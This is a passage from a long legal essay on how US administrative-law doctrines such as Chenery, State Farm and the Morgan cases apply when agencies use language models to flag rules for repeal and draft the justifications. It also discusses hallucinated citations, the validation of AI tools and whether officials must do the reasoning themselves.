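Suppose that the official decided in January to repeal the rule and asked a model in February to write the justification. If the official signs the justification together with the repeal, it is not post hoc under *Chenery*, although it is in the everyday sense. Courts look to the agency's official act, not to when someone made up their mind.

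A challenger would have to show, under *Department of Commerce*, that the justification was contrived. The prompt could be important evidence. "Draft the strongest case for repealing this rule" resembles what a supervisor might ask of a staff lawyer, which the Court has allowed. "We have to cut half our rules, so find a reason for this one that a court will accept" is much more damaging. It suggests that the agency's real reason was a numerical target, and that the agency chose the reason in the preamble, perhaps the burden on small landlords, because it sounded defensible. An official who signed that preamble would be in roughly the same position as Ross.

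Many real cases will fall between these examples. An official may start with a target, read the model's draft and come to believe it. The reason is then arguably genuine when the official signs, and the belief is hard to disprove. The challengers in the census case had emails and testimony that the government had left out of its original record. Without comparable evidence, most claims that a model's reasons are contrived will probably fail, including some that are true.

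### What a court orders when the reasons fail

A court that finds the agency's reasons inadequate normally sends the matter back to the agency (a remand). In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had barred a Michigan bank executive from the industry. An appeals court found legal errors in the agency's analysis but upheld the penalty based on its own view of the evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because the agency itself had to correct the errors and decide whether the penalty was still appropriate.

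The Court recognized an exception where the law would have compelled the agency to reach the same result. If a statute plainly forbids the record-keeping rule, a judge could uphold a poorly explained repeal, because on remand the agency would have to repeal the rule again. Four justices wrote in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969) that *Chenery* does not require courts to turn review into "a ping-pong game". This exception could help agencies that repeal "facially unlawful" rules, but only if they are right about the law. It does not help when the statute permits a rule without requiring it, because the agency could have kept the rule.

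Courts can excuse an agency's harmless errors, and the challenger normally has to show that a mistake caused harm, under *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009). If the model cited the wrong subsection in its March rationale and the preamble relied on interviews with inspectors, the mistake probably made no difference. But if the preamble relied on the model's misreading, the agency cannot call the error harmless just because its lawyers have since thought of a better reason. *Chenery* bars a court from upholding the decision on a reason the agency did not give when it acted.

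A court that remands the repeal may leave it in force or vacate it. Many courts follow the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993) and weigh how serious the agency's errors were, and so how likely it is to justify the same decision later, against the disruption that vacatur would cause. Owners may have thrown away their repair records after the repeal. Vacatur would restore the duty to keep records, but the discarded ones would still be missing, and a judge might excuse that gap without leaving the repeal in place. An agency with a model might also promise to fix its explanation within a week, but that promise should carry little weight because how fast the agency can write has no bearing on whether it has a good reason.

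In October 2026, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to limit vacatur, which could change these outcomes. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* described the question as whether the APA allows judges to vacate rules universally. The request almost certainly concerns the full Fifth Circuit's August 11, 2026 ruling. According to Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies' No Surprises Act Rule* (2026), that court affirmed the universal vacatur of two provisions on surprise medical bills and reversed it for a third. Sidley (2026), which represented the winning doctors, says the two provisions governed a figure central to payment disputes between doctors and insurers.

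The request was still pending when Reuters reported on it in mid-November 2026. If the justices agree by about mid-January to hear the case, they would normally decide it by early summer 2027. If they agree later, the decision would probably come in the following term.

In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court left open whether the APA permits vacatur at all, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The Biden administration had argued that it does not. According to JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*, Chief Justice Roberts called that argument "fairly radical and inconsistent" with established practice, since the D.C. Circuit and other appeals courts had long vacated unlawful rules for everyone. His reaction suggests some resistance, but it came before the Court's 2025 decision limiting nationwide injunctions. Law professor Ronald Levin told Reuters that sometimes "the only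 sensible solution is to wipe it off the books", according to Raw Story. Administrative law scholar Aditya Bamzai said that the government's position would let agencies keep enforcing a rule against everyone except the challengers, potentially for years.

### Whether cheap reasons weaken Chenery

Jackson's 1947 objection looks stronger now that language models can write the new opinion. The SEC took two years to replace its first order. If an agency can now produce a new rationale within days of losing in court, a challenger may spend years winning a case that changes only the explanation in the rule's preamble.

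For most repeals, though, writing is only part of the delay. Under *Regents*, an agency that wants to rely on new reasons must take new action, which for a repeal ordinarily means another round of notice and comment. Even if a model wrote every document instantly, two full 28-day OIRA reviews, one before the proposal and one before the final rule, and a 30-day comment period would take 86 days, plus time to consider the comments. OIRA may finish sooner, and courts sometimes let an agency rely on comments it has already received, but the agency usually cannot finish the process in a few days.

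An agency can repeal a rule faster under the good cause exception, which lets it skip notice and comment, but its main argument for doing so is that the old rule is illegal. If a court has just rejected that argument, rewording it with a language model won't make it correct. The agency would need a policy reason instead, and a repeal based on policy would usually have to go through notice and comment.

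When a court rejects an agency's reason, the delay in giving a new one can decide the outcome. The Court ruled on the census question on June 27, 2019, days before the date by which the government said it had to start printing the forms. Officials spent the next two weeks looking for a way to keep the question and then gave up. A language model could have supplied a dozen rationales overnight, but a reason produced that quickly would have looked even more contrived than the first. After *Regents*, the administration had seven months left in office and never completed a valid new rescission of DACA.

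Easily generated text does more damage to *Chenery*'s other purpose, making the agency exercise its own judgment. Frankfurter wanted a "clear indication" that the SEC had used the discretion Congress gave it. A careful preamble is weaker evidence of that when a model may have written it. A model can also produce ten alternative reasons before the official signs, and agencies have an incentive to include them all, because under *Regents* they can later expand on any reason they gave at the start. Courts often uphold a decision on one valid ground if the agency made clear that this ground was enough by itself. A long preamble could therefore protect a repeal better than a thoughtful one, unless judges ask whether the agency relied on each reason.

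The risk grows if challengers cannot get the repeal vacated. When a court vacates a repeal, the agency must apply the old rule until it finishes a new repeal, so the delay burdens the agency. If the court leaves the repeal in force, or protects only the plaintiffs, the delay mostly burdens people who benefited from the rule. They might wait years. The surprise-billing appeal took almost three, from the first notice of appeal in October 2023 to the full court's judgment in August 2026, according to Georgetown Law's *Texas Medical Association v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. An agency could replace its reasons many times in that period, and each new decision could require another lawsuit.

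## State Farm: testing a decision that began with a model's recommendation

An agency satisfies *Chenery* by giving its own reasons when it acts, but those reasons must also be good enough. The leading case on that requirement, *State Farm*, concerned a repeal. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) withdrew a rule meant to protect car occupants who did not buckle their seatbelts. Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 1983.

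### The repeal of the passive-restraint rule

The rule, Standard 208, began in 1967 as a requirement that cars have seatbelts. Too few people wore them, so regulators turned to airbags and automatic belts that stay attached to the door. These "passive" restraints work without any action by the occupant. Over about 60 rulemaking notices, the Transportation Department imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed the passive-restraint requirement. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose either device. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

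At that time NHTSA expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 manufacturers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency said it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points. It did not think such an uncertain benefit justified a cost of about $1 billion.

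Justice White wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) that this explanation justified at most a ban on the belts that did not work. NHTSA still believed that airbags saved lives, but its explanation contained "not one sentence" about requiring airbags alone. All nine justices agreed that this omission made the repeal arbitrary. The industry's lawyers raised objections to airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but under *Chenery* those came too late.

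The Court divided five to four over the detachable belts. The majority let NHTSA discount surveys in which automatic belts had more than doubled belt use, because the drivers surveyed were not typical. But it faulted the agency for not considering whether the 20 to 50 percent of drivers who already wore belts some of the time would leave an automatic belt attached. Drivers must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the agency's explanation adequate and thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a rule. In 1984 the Department of Transportation reinstated a passive-restraint requirement.

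The manufacturers argued that courts should review a repeal as leniently as a refusal to issue a rule. The Court disagreed, because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgment about how best to carry out the statute. It accepted that repeals may be easier to justify, since they impose fewer costs, but held that the same standard of review applies to issuing a rule and repealing one.

Under White's summary of that standard, a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to reflect a difference of view or agency expertise. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, match these failures to common errors of language models. An error in a model's output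 becomes a legal defect only when the agency makes it part of the decision.

### How a model's errors become the agency's

A single line in a prompt can introduce a factor that the law bars an agency from considering. The Clean Air Act bars the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering cost when it sets national air quality standards. DOGE's criteria for reviewing HUD's rules included whether a rule's private costs appear to outweigh its public benefits. If the EPA asked a model that question about an air quality standard and relaxed the standard based on the answer, it would have relied on a factor Congress told it to ignore. A target of cutting half of all rules has a similar problem, because statutes that create regulatory programs do not set numerical targets of this kind.

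Factors can also influence a model's recommendation without anyone putting them in the prompt. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* points out that vendors train models partly on social media posts, including racist ones, and that an agency cannot see what a model weighed. On this view, an agency that relies on a recommendation also relies on whatever produced it. The essay's example is a hiring model that Amazon trained mostly on men's résumés and abandoned after it had learned to penalize the word "women's". This is a serious objection when an agency accepts a score or ranking without checking it. The objection is weaker when an official checks the statute and the evidence and repeals the rule for reasons that are sufficient without the model, just as a staff lawyer's private dislike of landlords doesn't invalidate a sound memo.

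NHTSA's failure to consider an airbags-only rule is the standard example of ignoring an important aspect of a problem, and triage could easily repeat it. HUD's tool could recommend partial deletions, and one could have removed the belt option from Standard 208, leaving the airbags-only rule that NHTSA overlooked. But a model asked only whether the statute required passive restraints would not have been prompted to look for that alternative. It would also have lacked the evidence on inertia and occasional belt users unless someone had supplied the studies. Ascher and Lewis worry that models can take in only a limited amount of text and may mishandle long records. Current models can read far more than those of a few years ago, so a gap is now more likely to occur because nobody gave the model the old preamble.

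Under State Farm, agencies may ignore options that are remote or that nobody raised. NHTSA's mistake was to overlook an option that its own rule already allowed. When a model recommends repealing a rule, the comparable options would usually be narrower versions of the same requirement. For example, an agency repealing a three-year record-keeping duty should probably explain why one year would not be enough.

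Contradicting the evidence is the failure people most often associate with language models, because models sometimes invent studies, quotations and figures. Suppose the preamble to the record-keeping repeal cites a 2019 survey in which 94 percent of owners kept repair records voluntarily, but no such survey exists. The APA has no special rule about invented facts, so the usual harmless-error test applies. If the survey was the agency's only evidence that owners would keep records anyway, a court should set the repeal aside.

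The Americans for Prosperity Foundation warns that a court could strike down an "error-laden" rule even if the error is minor and easy to correct, because agencies usually have to defend a rule with the reasoning they published. This warning probably overstates the danger of one bad citation in a long preamble. But a judge or challenger who finds one invented source has good reason to check the others.

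A bad summary is harder to catch than an invented study, which anyone can search for. If a model writes that commenters "generally support" a repeal when the only letters with data oppose it, every sentence in the preamble may look plausible. Commenters can point out such errors if the agency publishes a proposal first, but if it skips comment, outsiders first see them in the final rule.

Courts seldom find a decision so implausible that no expert could have reached it. One that would qualify, described in The Regulatory Review, came from a program that Arkansas commissioned in 2016 to assess disabled patients' needs. The program reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". It was a state system and not a language model, but a language model that reads one section at a time could make a similar mistake by deleting a definition that twenty other sections use.

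Inconsistency is a more likely problem. Two housing programs may have almost identically worded record-keeping rules, and random sampling may lead the model to recommend deleting one and keeping the other. If the agency follows both recommendations, it must give a reason for treating similar programs differently beyond the fact that the model recommended it.

### Changing a policy

Agencies often repeal rules because new officials disagree with their predecessors, and the law allows this. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even a single, unplanned expletive on television as indecent, after years of tolerating such slips. The Supreme Court upheld the change, holding that an agency must show that it knows it is changing policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old.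 The agency must give a more detailed explanation when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Labor Department failed this test. Since 1978 it had treated service advisors, the dealership employees who sell repairs, as exempt from overtime pay. It reversed itself in 2011 with almost no explanation, although dealers had based their pay systems on the exemption. The Court therefore refused to defer to the new rule.

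The Court restated these duties in April 2025 in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let two companies sell flavored e-cigarette liquids, and a lower court ruled against it, accusing it of a "regulatory switcheroo". Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the justices unanimously threw out that ruling. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that agencies may change position if they explain why, acknowledge the change and consider people's serious reliance on the old policy. On three issues, the Court found the FDA's decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance. The fourth issue was that the FDA had told companies their marketing plans would be "critical" and then did not look at them. The FDA did not contest that this was a change, and the Court sent the case back for the lower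 court to reconsider whether the change mattered.

Repealing a rule almost automatically shows that the agency knows it is changing policy. The other duties are harder to meet with a tool that reads only the rule and the statute. Suppose HUD adopted the record-keeping rule after finding that a third of owners could not show when they had last serviced their boilers. That finding would be in the original preamble, which the tool does not read. If HUD now says the records serve no purpose, it must address the finding, perhaps by showing that inspectors have since begun testing boilers themselves. The statute also doesn't show who has relied on the rule, such as tenants who use the records in disputes over neglected repairs.

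*The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)*, by Reed Shaw of the legal group Governing for Impact in Notice & Comment, adds that people's reliance on a policy can affect how an agency ends it, as well as whether it does. In the DACA case, the government was at fault partly because it didn't consider a longer wind-down. If a repeal began as one of a thousand rows in a model's output, someone would have to consider whether that particular rule needs a transition period.

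### From "not required" to "delete"

SweetREX asked whether a statute required each section, and its default for a "no" was deletion. That answer doesn't distinguish between rules that Congress has forbidden and rules that it has left to the agency's choice:

| What the statute does | What the agency may do | What it must explain if it repeals the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the rule | Repeal it | Why the statute forbids the rule, a question the court decides for itself |
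| Permits the rule but does not require it | Keep, amend or repeal it | Why repeal is a good use of its discretion |
| Requires the rule | Keep it, or replace it with another that meets the requirement | No explanation would justify repealing it without a replacement |

The gap in HUD's reasoning is in the middle row. If no statute requires owners to keep repair records, HUD can keep or repeal the rule, but it has not yet given a reason for repealing it. Nothing has changed since HUD adopted the rule. The statute did not require the records then either, and HUD still thought the rule worthwhile.

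An agency might try to fill the gap in its explanation by citing a general policy of keeping only the rules that Congress requires. That is a reason, since a new administration may prefer fewer rules, and it could be enough to repeal a provision that nobody uses. But the policy doesn't address what a particular rule achieves, so it would probably not justify repealing a rule based on findings about safety or fraud. *State Farm* requires an agency to connect the facts to its choice, and this policy would lead to the same choice whatever the facts were.

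An adequate explanation can be short. HUD might say that inspectors asked for repair records in 12 of 4,000 inspections last year, that keeping them takes each owner about six hours a year, and that it considered a one-year retention period but found that inspectors would not use those records either. It would answer the tenants who said they needed the records by pointing to another source of evidence. Comparing the rule with the statute would not produce these facts, so someone would have to gather them, and a model could help.

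Officials have cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in support of this kind of triage, but the decision does not remove the gap. The Supreme Court ended deference only on what statutes mean, and it noted that the APA still requires deferential review of agencies' policymaking and factfinding. It also recognized that some statutes give agencies discretion, and a rule issued under such a statute is lawful if it stays within the limits Congress set. A rule isn't unlawful just because it dates from the years when courts deferred to agencies, since the agency's reading of the statute may also have been the best one.

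In the April 2025 memorandum, the White House told agencies to repeal any regulation that "clearly exceeds the agency's statutory authority or is otherwise unlawful", which is a narrower category than "not required". The memorandum's reason for skipping public comment is that the law compels the repeal, which makes sense only for rules in the top row of the table. The record-keeping rule would not qualify for repeal without comment just because a model's answer was "no". An agency that skips comment must still satisfy *State Farm*, because section 706 applies to final rules however the agency issued them.

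In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a decision on the memorandum's own list, the Court blocked enforcement of an air pollution rule because the EPA probably had not adequately answered a concern that commenters raised, not because it lacked authority. Agencies that use that case to review old rules will face the same test when they repeal those rules.

Recent decisions make repeal easier to defend when the statute forbids the rule. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), immigrant groups challenged an agreement that let the Internal Revenue Service give taxpayers' addresses to immigration authorities. The D.C. Circuit held that the statute clearly allowed this, so asking the agency why it had changed its view would be "a useless formality". Notice & Comment stresses that the ruling concerns what a statute means, and that agencies must still explain their policy choices.

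The same court has since questioned whether *Chenery* still applies to purely legal questions. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026) describes a case about a 2020 rule on air pollution permits, in which Judge Karen Henderson called the application of *Chenery* "far from certain". The panel did not have to decide, because the EPA had offered the legal ground when it issued the rule. If later courts accept the idea, government lawyers could defend a repeal by arguing for the first time in court that the old rule was illegal, possibly using an argument found with a model. But they would have to convince the judge that the statute forbids the rule. If they showed only that the statute does not require it, HUD would still have to explain why it chose to repeal the rule.

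Legal and policy errors in triage have different consequences. A court decides for itself what a statute means and follows the agency's reading only if it is persuasive, so one misreading can lead a court to overturn a repeal that rests on it. The agency has much more discretion over policy.

### How deferential the review is

*State Farm* is famous partly because agencies do not often lose so badly. Eighteen days earlier, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Court had upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that certain nuclear wastes in permanent storage would release nothing into the environment. Nobody could verify that assumption, and the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty. The Court said judges should be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

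*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) is the more useful precedent for repeals. The Federal Communications Commission had repealed or loosened limits on owning several broadcasters or newspapers in one market. It predicted that this would not harm ownership by women and minorities, though its data were sparse. The Court unanimously upheld the decision as "reasonable and reasonably explained". The Commission had asked for evidence of harm and received little, and the APA did not require it to conduct its own studies.

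The trend continued in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided a case about a proposed railway in Utah. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains that the Court gave agencies "substantial deference" on what to include in an environmental impact statement, the study that federal law requires before major projects. The case arose under a different statute, but it suggests that the Court is reluctant to second-guess how thoroughly an agency has studied a question.

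Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, traces the history back to the 1920s and concludes that a court should strike down a policy choice only if the agency gave no reason or acted on a "whim". Under this approach, courts should first decide independently whether the action is lawful and only then ask, very deferentially, whether it is reasonable. This is more lenient than *State Farm*, where NHTSA lost even though it could point to changed facts and a billion-dollar cost. But separating the two steps is useful for reading a triage spreadsheet. DOGE's criteria mixed legal and policy questions, and an agency that repeals a rule after a "no" needs to know whether the "no" answered a legal question or a policy one.

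Deference lowers the amount of evidence an agency needs, but the agency still has to discuss the evidence it has. *State Farm* allows a repeal based on serious uncertainty if the agency explains what is uncertain and, generally, why it acted before looking for more evidence. The agency may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'", which a model can do for any rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.

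### The older cases on computer models

Agencies have used computers to make predictions for decades, and courts have developed duties for agencies that do so. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the EPA had used a computer model to compare the likely costs and emissions of different limits for coal-fired power plants. The court upheld the standards and accepted that such tools could improve decisions, but it named safeguards. Ascher and Lewis quote one of them, that responsibility for policy "remains with the agency rather than the computer". From this and later cases, they conclude that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and method, defend any part that a challenger attacks, and be "conscious of the limits of the model". Agencies may also have to publish technical data in time for comment.

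The clearest example of a breach is *Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), a Sixth Circuit case in which the EPA had loosened sulfur dioxide limits for two power plants near Cleveland. An earlier model had overstated the plants' effect on the air, so the agency switched to another, called CRSTER. It did not validate CRSTER at the plants, which stood beside Lake Erie, where pollution might not disperse as it does inland. The court found it arbitrary to use the model without that validation. On rehearing, the Sixth Circuit (1986) reaffirmed its decision and rejected the idea that it should defer to the EPA simply because the dispute concerned a scientific model.

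A high score on a general legal test shows little about how often a language model misreads housing statutes, just as accuracy elsewhere did not show that CRSTER worked beside a lake. HUD could have its lawyers classify a random sample of sections without seeing the model's answers, then compare their answers with the model's. If the lawyers checked 60 recommended deletions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, or up to 50 mistakes among 1,000 deletions. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the upper limit would fall to about 1 percent, or ten mistakes.

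Other parts of the doctrine are harder to apply. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a Note in the Harvard Law Review, contrasts machine learning with the model in *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), which the National Marine Fisheries Service used to project the decline of beluga whales in Cook Inlet. The court could discuss that model's variables, such as growth rates and deaths from killer whales, because each described something in the world. The billions of numbers inside a machine-learning system have no such individual meaning, so an agency can offer only what the Note calls second-order evidence, such as how engineers designed, trained and tested the system. The Note argues that this evidence may satisfy a court without showing that a particular output makes sense.

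The Note tests this with three hypothetical rules. In the first, the Securities and Exchange Commission's model flags that companies making certain short-term loans of securities often appear risky, and staff confirm the pattern from enforcement records. The Commission can then defend its new disclosure rule without mentioning the model. In the second, the FDA's model flags a combination of drug features as dangerous to children, but nobody can explain why, so the agency has to defend the rule with the model's track record. In the third, the Social Security Administration uses a model to approve strong disability claims and delay weak ones, so the system keeps making decisions after judicial review has ended. The Note suggests annual reports on how such systems perform and a way to challenge their continued use.

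Rule triage is usually closest to the securities example, because the regulation and the statute are short enough for an official to read and then confirm or reject the model's answer. Ascher and Lewis would require an agency to explain how it chose, prompted and tested any language model it uses in rulemaking. That seems right when the agency offers the output as evidence, for example by stating in a preamble that a model reviewed 40,000 comments and found no new data. It seems excessive when the agency used the model only to identify a rule and then built its own case for repeal. Many agencies find candidates for repeal by asking trade associations, and courts do not require them to show that the associations are reliable.

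The *Baltimore Gas* line of cases may help agencies less than they expect. The *Machine Rulemaking* Note gives two grounds for the special deference in that case: the agency's expertise and real uncertainty about the answer. The FDA, for example, knows about drugs but has no comparable expertise in designing machine-learning systems. An agency may also use a complicated tool for a simple task. A judge can check whether a statute requires a rule, so the tool's sophistication is no reason to defer.

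The Note's concern about systems that change as they learn from use needs adjusting for language models. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed until the vendor replaces it, which happens often, and a test of one version does not validate the next. An agency that tested its tool in March and used it in June would need to know whether the model had changed.

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose that courts scrutinize AI use more closely when Congress gave the agency a broad mandate, when the AI did substantive drafting or analysis, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. Summaries and searches would get less scrutiny. No precedent they cite adopts this test, and the first factor is hard to reconcile with the deference agencies usually receive under broad statutes. They also say that AI cannot currently weigh evidence and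 give reasons for a choice, but current models can produce reasoned comparisons of evidence, sometimes good ones. The more durable part of their argument concerns who makes the value judgments that Congress assigned to the agency.

### A 2025 comparison with a real rule

*AI-Generated Regulation* (Raso 2025), a January 2025 report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares a model's draft of a rule with the version the Transportation Department issued. The rule requires airlines to refund baggage fees when bags arrive late. Raso gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, the department's 2021 proposal and the substantive comments, and asked it to write the final rule. The department had received about 29 comments, including 14 from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso then repeated the exercise with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from the consumer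 side.

| Issue | Proposed rule | Department's final rule | Model, all comments | Model, four comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due, domestic flights | After 12 hours | After 12 hours | After 18 hours | After 12 hours |
| Refund due, international flights | After 25 hours | After 15 or 30 hours, depending on flight length | After 30 hours | After 15 hours |
| Clock starts | When passengers can leave the plane | When passengers can leave the plane | When the passenger reports the bag missing | When passengers can leave the plane |
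| Bag waiting at the airport counts as delivered | Yes, once the airline tells the passenger | No, the passenger must collect it | Yes, once the airline tells the passenger | No |

With all the comments, every important change the model made to the proposal favored the airlines. With the balanced set, its draft was much closer to the real rule. Raso concluded that the number of comments on each side had probably influenced the model, whereas an agency must respond to the strength of the arguments. The experiment can't quite establish this, because removing comments also removed some of their content. And with only one draft reported for each set, chance could explain part of the difference.

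The draft's explanations were a clearer weakness. Its justification for the longer deadlines was that low-cost and international carriers faced "operational challenges" and that passengers would still receive their bags in good time. The draft did not explain why those challenges justified 18 hours instead of 12, or answer the consumer groups that wanted shorter deadlines. The department addressed such points in its own explanation, saying, for instance, that airlines on infrequent routes could hire couriers and that a very short deadline might remove airlines' incentive to hurry once they owed a refund. The model did better at summarizing comments, which Raso thought could save staff significant time.

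Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the test is a poor guide to what current models can draft, but its design is still useful. An agency could take an old docket, keep the arguments constant, vary only the number of letters making each one, and run the model many times on each version. If the recommended deadline changed with the number of letters, the agency would know not to use that model to weigh comments.

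## Must an official do the reasoning?

*State Farm* already covers bad explanations, such as one from a model that counts comment letters instead of weighing their arguments. Scholars disagree about whether a repeal is lawful when the explanation is adequate but nobody at the agency has worked through the reasons. For example, a model might draft a preamble for the record-keeping repeal that cites the inspection figures, considers a one-year retention period and answers every serious comment. The official with power to repeal the rule then skims the draft, sees nothing alarming and signs it. The agency has given adequate reasons at the time it acted, as *Chenery* requires. Older cases offer support for both sides.

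### The argument that people must reason

Dooling takes the strictest view in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, arguing that officials with a legal duty to give reasons breach it by handing over the writing, because writing is part of thinking: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Judges sometimes settle on a result and then find that they can't write the opinion, because setting out the steps exposes one that fails. An official who receives a finished draft misses that chance to find a flaw in the reasoning.

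*Ghostwriting the Government* (Dooling 2025), a longer version of the argument, covers agency heads, legislators who rely on lobbyists' bills, and judges who rely on clerks' drafts. Dooling was surprised to find that, of the three, regulators have the strongest legal obligation to put their reasons in writing. Judges often explain themselves without any legal duty to do so.

On this view, editing a model's draft isn't enough either, because a busy editor tends to accept the draft's framing. If the draft is about whether owners should keep repair records for three years or one, an official might improve every sentence without wondering why inspectors so rarely request the records. Dooling considers a rule the work of the whole agency, so staff may draft the preamble for a cabinet secretary, but contractors, interest groups and AI systems may not.

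Aida reaches a similar conclusion from the history of section 553. Congress wrote it when only people could read and answer comments, so its procedures suit the way people think. An employee told to write a rebuttal may develop qualms while writing it, but Aida doubts that a model would. Aida limits this argument to present conditions. If models become better than people at predicting, for example, which drugs are too dangerous to sell, Aida argues that courts should adapt the procedure, perhaps by requiring benchmark tests or expert review of the code.

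Ascher and Lewis argue for a floor of "substantive human involvement", which would let agencies rely on models more than Dooling would. Section 553 lets an agency adopt a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and the Supreme Court has told agencies to "examine the relevant data". An agency that approves a text without doing this work has not met the requirement, however good the text is, and its preamble falsely implies that the work was done. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They focus on rubber-stamping and leave lighter uses of AI for later analysis.

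### The argument that the published reasons are what count

The opposing view, set out by Jones and Ünel in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, is based on how courts review rules. A court asks whether the evidence supports the rule, whether the agency answered significant comments and whether the explanation is coherent. It will strike down a rule that fails these tests, whether or not a model helped write it. If the rule passes on its face, the court is unlikely to investigate how the agency used AI unless something else suggests that the agency relied on it too heavily.

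Jones and Ünel also doubt that the human process was ever as thoughtful as it is supposed to be. Agencies largely settle their rules before asking for comments. Interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit, and agencies respond mainly so that their rules will hold up in court. If courts have long accepted preambles that lawyers wrote for litigation, it is hard to see why they should demand real deliberation only when an agency uses a model.

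Agencies still have reasons to be careful under this position. A judge who already distrusts a rule may turn against it after learning that a model wrote the justification. Jones and Ünel think an agency is safer if it picks from three possible standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each set out by its model, than if it adopts the model's only proposal without further explanation. In the second case, the agency may have failed to consider alternatives, which would be a defect with or without AI.

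In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese emphasizes the need to test AI tools. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its ozone standard, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. The EPA could not lawfully adopt that number just because ChatGPT recommended it. The agency would need evidence on health effects, a comparison of other limits and an explanation of its choice. But Coglianese sees almost nothing inherently unlawful in relying on a tool that the agency has shown to work, even, in theory, for policy decisions. If a tool demonstrably outperforms people at a task, deliberately refusing to use it would itself probably be arbitrary.

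That kind of proof is easier for repeated tasks than for single policy choices. The EPA, for example, essentially sets one national standard per pollutant, so it cannot count how often a model gets the standard right. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes building judicial review around such testing. Courts would check that an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer less to its claims of expertise. Current law does not work this way, and an audit of a tool would not show who made the value judgments in a particular rule.

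Both sides cite the safeguard from *Sierra Club v. Costle* that keeps responsibility for policy with the agency. Ascher and Lewis read it as requiring human involvement, while Coglianese thinks an agency can satisfy it by validating the tool. In that case, the EPA itself had interpreted and explained its model's results, so the court did not have to choose between these readings.

### The Morgan cases

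The best authority for a personal duty to reason is a 1936 Supreme Court decision on livestock market rates. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without reading the evidence or their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to department employees. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and held that, if the allegations were true, the agencies had not received the hearing that the statute required.

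The court also answered the published-reasons argument. Evidence supporting the Secretary's findings was no defense, because courts give weight to such findings on the assumption that the officer who made them has considered the evidence. That assumption would be false for a preamble that nobody at the agency has thought about.

Two facts limit how far this applies. Hughes was interpreting a statute that required a "full hearing" in a proceeding that resembled a trial, whereas section 553 gives the public only a chance to comment. He also allowed "competent subordinates" to sift and analyze the evidence, as long as the deciding officer then considered that evidence.

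By the time the case returned to the Court, the Secretary had testified that he had dipped into the record and relied heavily on findings prepared by department staff. In *Morgan et al. v. United States et al* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order because the market agencies had not had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them, not because the Secretary had relied on staff. The Court said it was not its role to probe his "mental processes".

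In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court turned that remark into a firm rule. A trial court had let the market agencies question the Secretary at length about whom he had consulted and how thoroughly he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination", since nobody may question a judge that way. Courts have since allowed such questioning when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

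Under *Morgan*, the official has to consider the matter, at least where the law requires a hearing, but challengers can rarely find out whether the official did. Jones and Ünel think this largely settles how a lawsuit will go. Ascher and Lewis think the duty still binds the agency even though it is hard to enforce, and that the agency's lawyers should tell it so.

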